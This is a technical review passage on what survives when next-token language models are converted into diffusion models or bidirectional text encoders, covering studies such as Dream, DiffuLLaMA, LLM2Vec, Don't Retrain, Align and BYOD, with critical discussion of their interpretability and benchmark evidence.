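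Dream's extra training text could also have changed which edges matter most. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the objective, the way the model generates text and the data all changed together. Training a copy of Qwen2.5 further on the same text with next-token prediction would show how many edges the data alone replaces.

A model converted with less training can still share fewer edges with its parent. *BYOD* reports that DiffuLLaMA's conversion used 65 billion tokens, about a ninth of Dream's, yet DiffuLLaMA shares fewer edges with its parent than Dream does on three of the four tasks. The difference could come from the training recipe or from the parent models, which were trained on very different amounts of text.

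### Are the converted components less specialised?

Kong and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the outputs of each model's 100 most important components. They measured the gap between the scores of a component's top two tokens, which should be large if the component strongly favours one answer. On the years task, the average gap was 3.11 in Qwen2.5 and 0.09 in Dream. They conclude that next-token models depend more on a few specialised components, while converted models spread the evidence across more components.

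However, the gap in LLaMA-2 was only 0.11, close to Dream's, and in DiffuLLaMA it was 0.04. Qwen2.5 therefore differs from the other three models, including LLaMA-2, which is also a next-token model. The gap also increases with the length of a component's output vector. One late MLP in Qwen2.5 produced an average top score of 198 on years, compared with 8 for the same MLP in Dream, so the two models' raw gaps aren't on the same scale.

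A different measure compared the scores of person names with those of other tokens near the top of each component's list. The median difference fell from 0.90 in Qwen2.5 to 0.31 in Dream after conversion, and from 0.89 in LLaMA-2 to 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. This is better evidence for weaker specialisation because both pairs changed in the same direction. However, it covers only one task, and the lens may decode components less well after conversion.

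Kong and colleagues' automated descriptions of individual neurons add little. On Countdown, an arithmetic task, the most common description of DiffuLLaMA's active early neurons was "synonyms for happiness or joy", which is hard to connect with the task.

### The same layer profile, different circuits

The shift towards early layers is compatible with the finding of Goel and colleagues that Dream kept Qwen2.5's layer profile, because the profile measures only how much each layer changes the residual stream's direction. Edge attribution instead shows which contributions matter when one detail of the prompt changes, such as the target number in Countdown.

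An early layer could change the residual stream's direction by the same amount whether it adds information about grammar or about the numbers in a Countdown problem. If conversion replaces the grammar information with the number information, the profile stays the same, but the Countdown circuit gains an early component. The 1,000 selected edges are also only about 0.1% of all edges, so a circuit can change a lot without much effect on a layer's overall output.

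Late layers can also remain active when the average shifts earlier. On Countdown, 28 of Qwen2.5's 30 listed edges start in layer 20 or later, and the other two are in the first layer. Dream's list has 14 edges that start at the input or in layer 0, and 16 that start in layer 21 or later. Ten of those late edges are also in Qwen2.5's list. If the lists are reliable, Dream kept much of Qwen2.5's final processing and added a large amount of early processing. Its centre of gravity at layer 4.8 would then be an average of two separate groups of edges, with little happening at that depth.

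Dream still looks up facts mainly in early MLPs at the subject tokens, but the vectors entering those MLPs now also contain the relation. Its attention sinks now move during generation.

### Converting a model into an encoder

Developers also convert next-token models into BERT-style encoders, which turn a text into vectors for tasks such as search. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, used a recipe with three steps:

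1. Remove the causal mask.
2. Train the model to fill in masked tokens, predicting each one at the position before it.
3. Run each sentence through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and train the two resulting vectors to be more similar to each other than to those of other sentences.

The second step uses the same one-position shift as Dream but doesn't train the model to generate an answer from a row of masks. It lasts only 1,000 updates, with 32 texts each. BehnamGhader and colleagues kept the parent's weights fixed and trained small matrices added to them, a method called LoRA. They used English Wikipedia, which was presumably in the models' earlier training data, so new knowledge is less likely to explain the results than it is with Dream.

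The table shows average scores on 56 datasets that test how useful the text vectors are for search, clustering and similar tasks.

| Model | Causal mask | Mask removed, no training | After masked training | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

Removing the causal mask lowered LLaMA-3's score by more than 13 points, and the brief masked training more than recovered the loss. A model couldn't relearn language from 32,000 texts, so most of the computation it needed must have survived the removal of the mask. The training probably taught LLaMA-3 to use that computation when it can also attend to later tokens.

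To find out why Mistral-7B improved without any training, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through the models with and without the causal mask and compared the vectors at each layer. Removing the mask changed the vectors at almost every layer and position in LLaMA-2 and a smaller LLaMA model. In Mistral-7B, the vectors stayed very similar throughout. The result held for other texts and other versions of Mistral.

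BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral was trained with some form of bidirectional attention, perhaps by letting it read the opening part of a text in both directions. Alternatively, Mistral's attention heads may give so little weight to tokens after the current one that removing the causal mask hardly changes the vectors. That would explain why the vectors are similar but not why the score rose, unless it rose because the vectors were averaged differently. The researchers gave tokens near the end of the text more weight in the average when they used the causal mask, but weighted all tokens equally when they removed it. Measuring how much attention Mistral gives to later tokens without the mask would help decide between these explanations.

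*Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that even Mistral becomes worse at using examples in the prompt when producing text embeddings after it is converted to bidirectional attention. It also notes that most bidirectional embedding models start from Mistral-7B, so their success may not carry over to other base models.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used probes for word meaning to examine models converted with the LLM2Vec recipe. Bidirectional attention alone could make a word's vector less informative about the text before it. This may be partly because attention to later words leaves less for earlier ones. Adding the recipe's third step improved the vectors on most of the tasks.

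In every layer of the Llama models, bidirectional attention also made the vectors point in more varied directions. Vectors in next-token models often cluster in a narrow range of directions, and this result suggests that the causal mask contributes to the clustering. But this result doesn't show which circuits survived the conversion.

### Holding the new model close to its parent

*Don't Retrain, Align* tests directly whether a diffusion model can reuse its parent's internal vectors. During conversion, a frozen copy of the parent reads the complete text with its causal mask, while the new model reads a masked version with bidirectional attention. The training loss adds a penalty for differences between their vectors:

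$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{\ell,i}\left(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,i},\, h^{\text{parent}}_{\ell,i}\big)\right)$$

The average runs over every layer ℓ and position *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used Qwen3 models and measured how often at least one of ten attempts solved a HumanEval programming task. With 200,000 training steps, the penalty raised this score from 24.9% to 31.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the one with 1.7 billion.

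The results don't establish the paper's conclusion that language representations are universal regardless of generation order, because they cover only programming and the penalty does more than preserve old vectors. At a masked position, the parent's vector is computed with the missing word visible, so the new model has to infer the word to match it. The penalty therefore adds a training signal about the missing word in every layer. Applying the penalty only at visible positions would separate the effect of this signal from the benefit of preserving old vectors.

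A strong penalty could also discourage the new model from using text on the right, because the parent's vectors contain no information about it. At 0.6 billion parameters, the HumanEval score was 22.6% with λ = 1, 26.8% with λ = 5, 31.0% with λ = 10 and 29.3% with λ = 20. The drop at λ = 20 may mean that too strong a penalty lowers the score. But the weakest penalty did worse than no penalty, which suggests that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

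The benefit of staying close to the parent also depends on the layer. Applying the penalty only to the lowest third of the layers gave 25.0%, almost the same as no penalty. The middle third gave 31.1% and the top third 31.7%, as good as applying it to all layers. This fits with Kong and colleagues' evidence that conversion adds computation in the early layers, since keeping those layers close to the parent would then help least. But with only one attempt per task, applying the penalty to all layers was clearly best, at 18.0% against 9.0% for the top third.

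A further experiment converted the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its token vectors and all its MLPs frozen. The HumanEval score rose slightly, and training ran up to twice as fast. If MLPs store much of what a model knows, a diffusion model can evidently use that knowledge without changing the MLPs, at least for writing code. The attention layers still had to learn to provide suitable inputs to the MLPs.

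The method doesn't yet match Dream overall. Its largest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval tasks with a single attempt, compared with Dream's 56.7%. Within ten attempts, it solved slightly more than Dream, 61.6% compared with 59.2%.

### Keeping every original weight

*BYOD* keeps even more of the parent model. Kuiper and Bagheri froze all the original weights in four instruction-tuned models and trained LoRA matrices only for the attention queries and values. The added weights make up 4% to 6% of each finished model. Training used at most 102.4 million tokens and took three to four hours on one GPU.

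The table shows the published scores averaged by task type, with the parent model first and the converted model second. The multiple-choice column covers five benchmarks, and the other two columns cover two each.

| Parent | Multiple choice | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.2 → 59.8 | 73.6 → 46.8 | 74.0 → 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8 → 54.2 | 85.2 → 48.0 | 82.5 → 36.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.8 → 56.2 | 72.4 → 43.2 | 83.0 → 40.8 |
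| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 → 54.6 | 67.2 → 45.6 | 63.6 → 37.2 |

Three of the four models kept their multiple-choice scores. The training data included examples from some of the same benchmarks, which may have hidden a loss of knowledge. But the models couldn't have learned everything these questions cover from 102.4 million tokens, so most of the answers must still come from the frozen weights.

The models lost 22 to 37 points in maths and 26 to 46 in programming. Answer length may again partly explain the losses, because a program needs many tokens that fit together, unlike a single-letter multiple-choice answer. In a version of the Llama conversion that trained for twice as long, 28% of the HumanEval programs were not valid code, compared with none of the parent model's. The converted model may still be capable of solving some of these tasks but make mistakes in writing out the solution when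 it fills in several tokens at once.

Doubling the training raised Llama's average across all nine benchmarks by only half a point, so the short training run alone doesn't explain the remaining losses. Training only queries and values may be too restrictive, or the model may need far more training in generating long answers from masks.

The converted Qwen2.5 would be better than Dream for testing which circuits survive, because it keeps all its original weights and was trained on over 5,000 times less new text. Repeating Kong and colleagues' experiment on it would show whether the early-layer shift on Countdown appears when only the queries and values can change.
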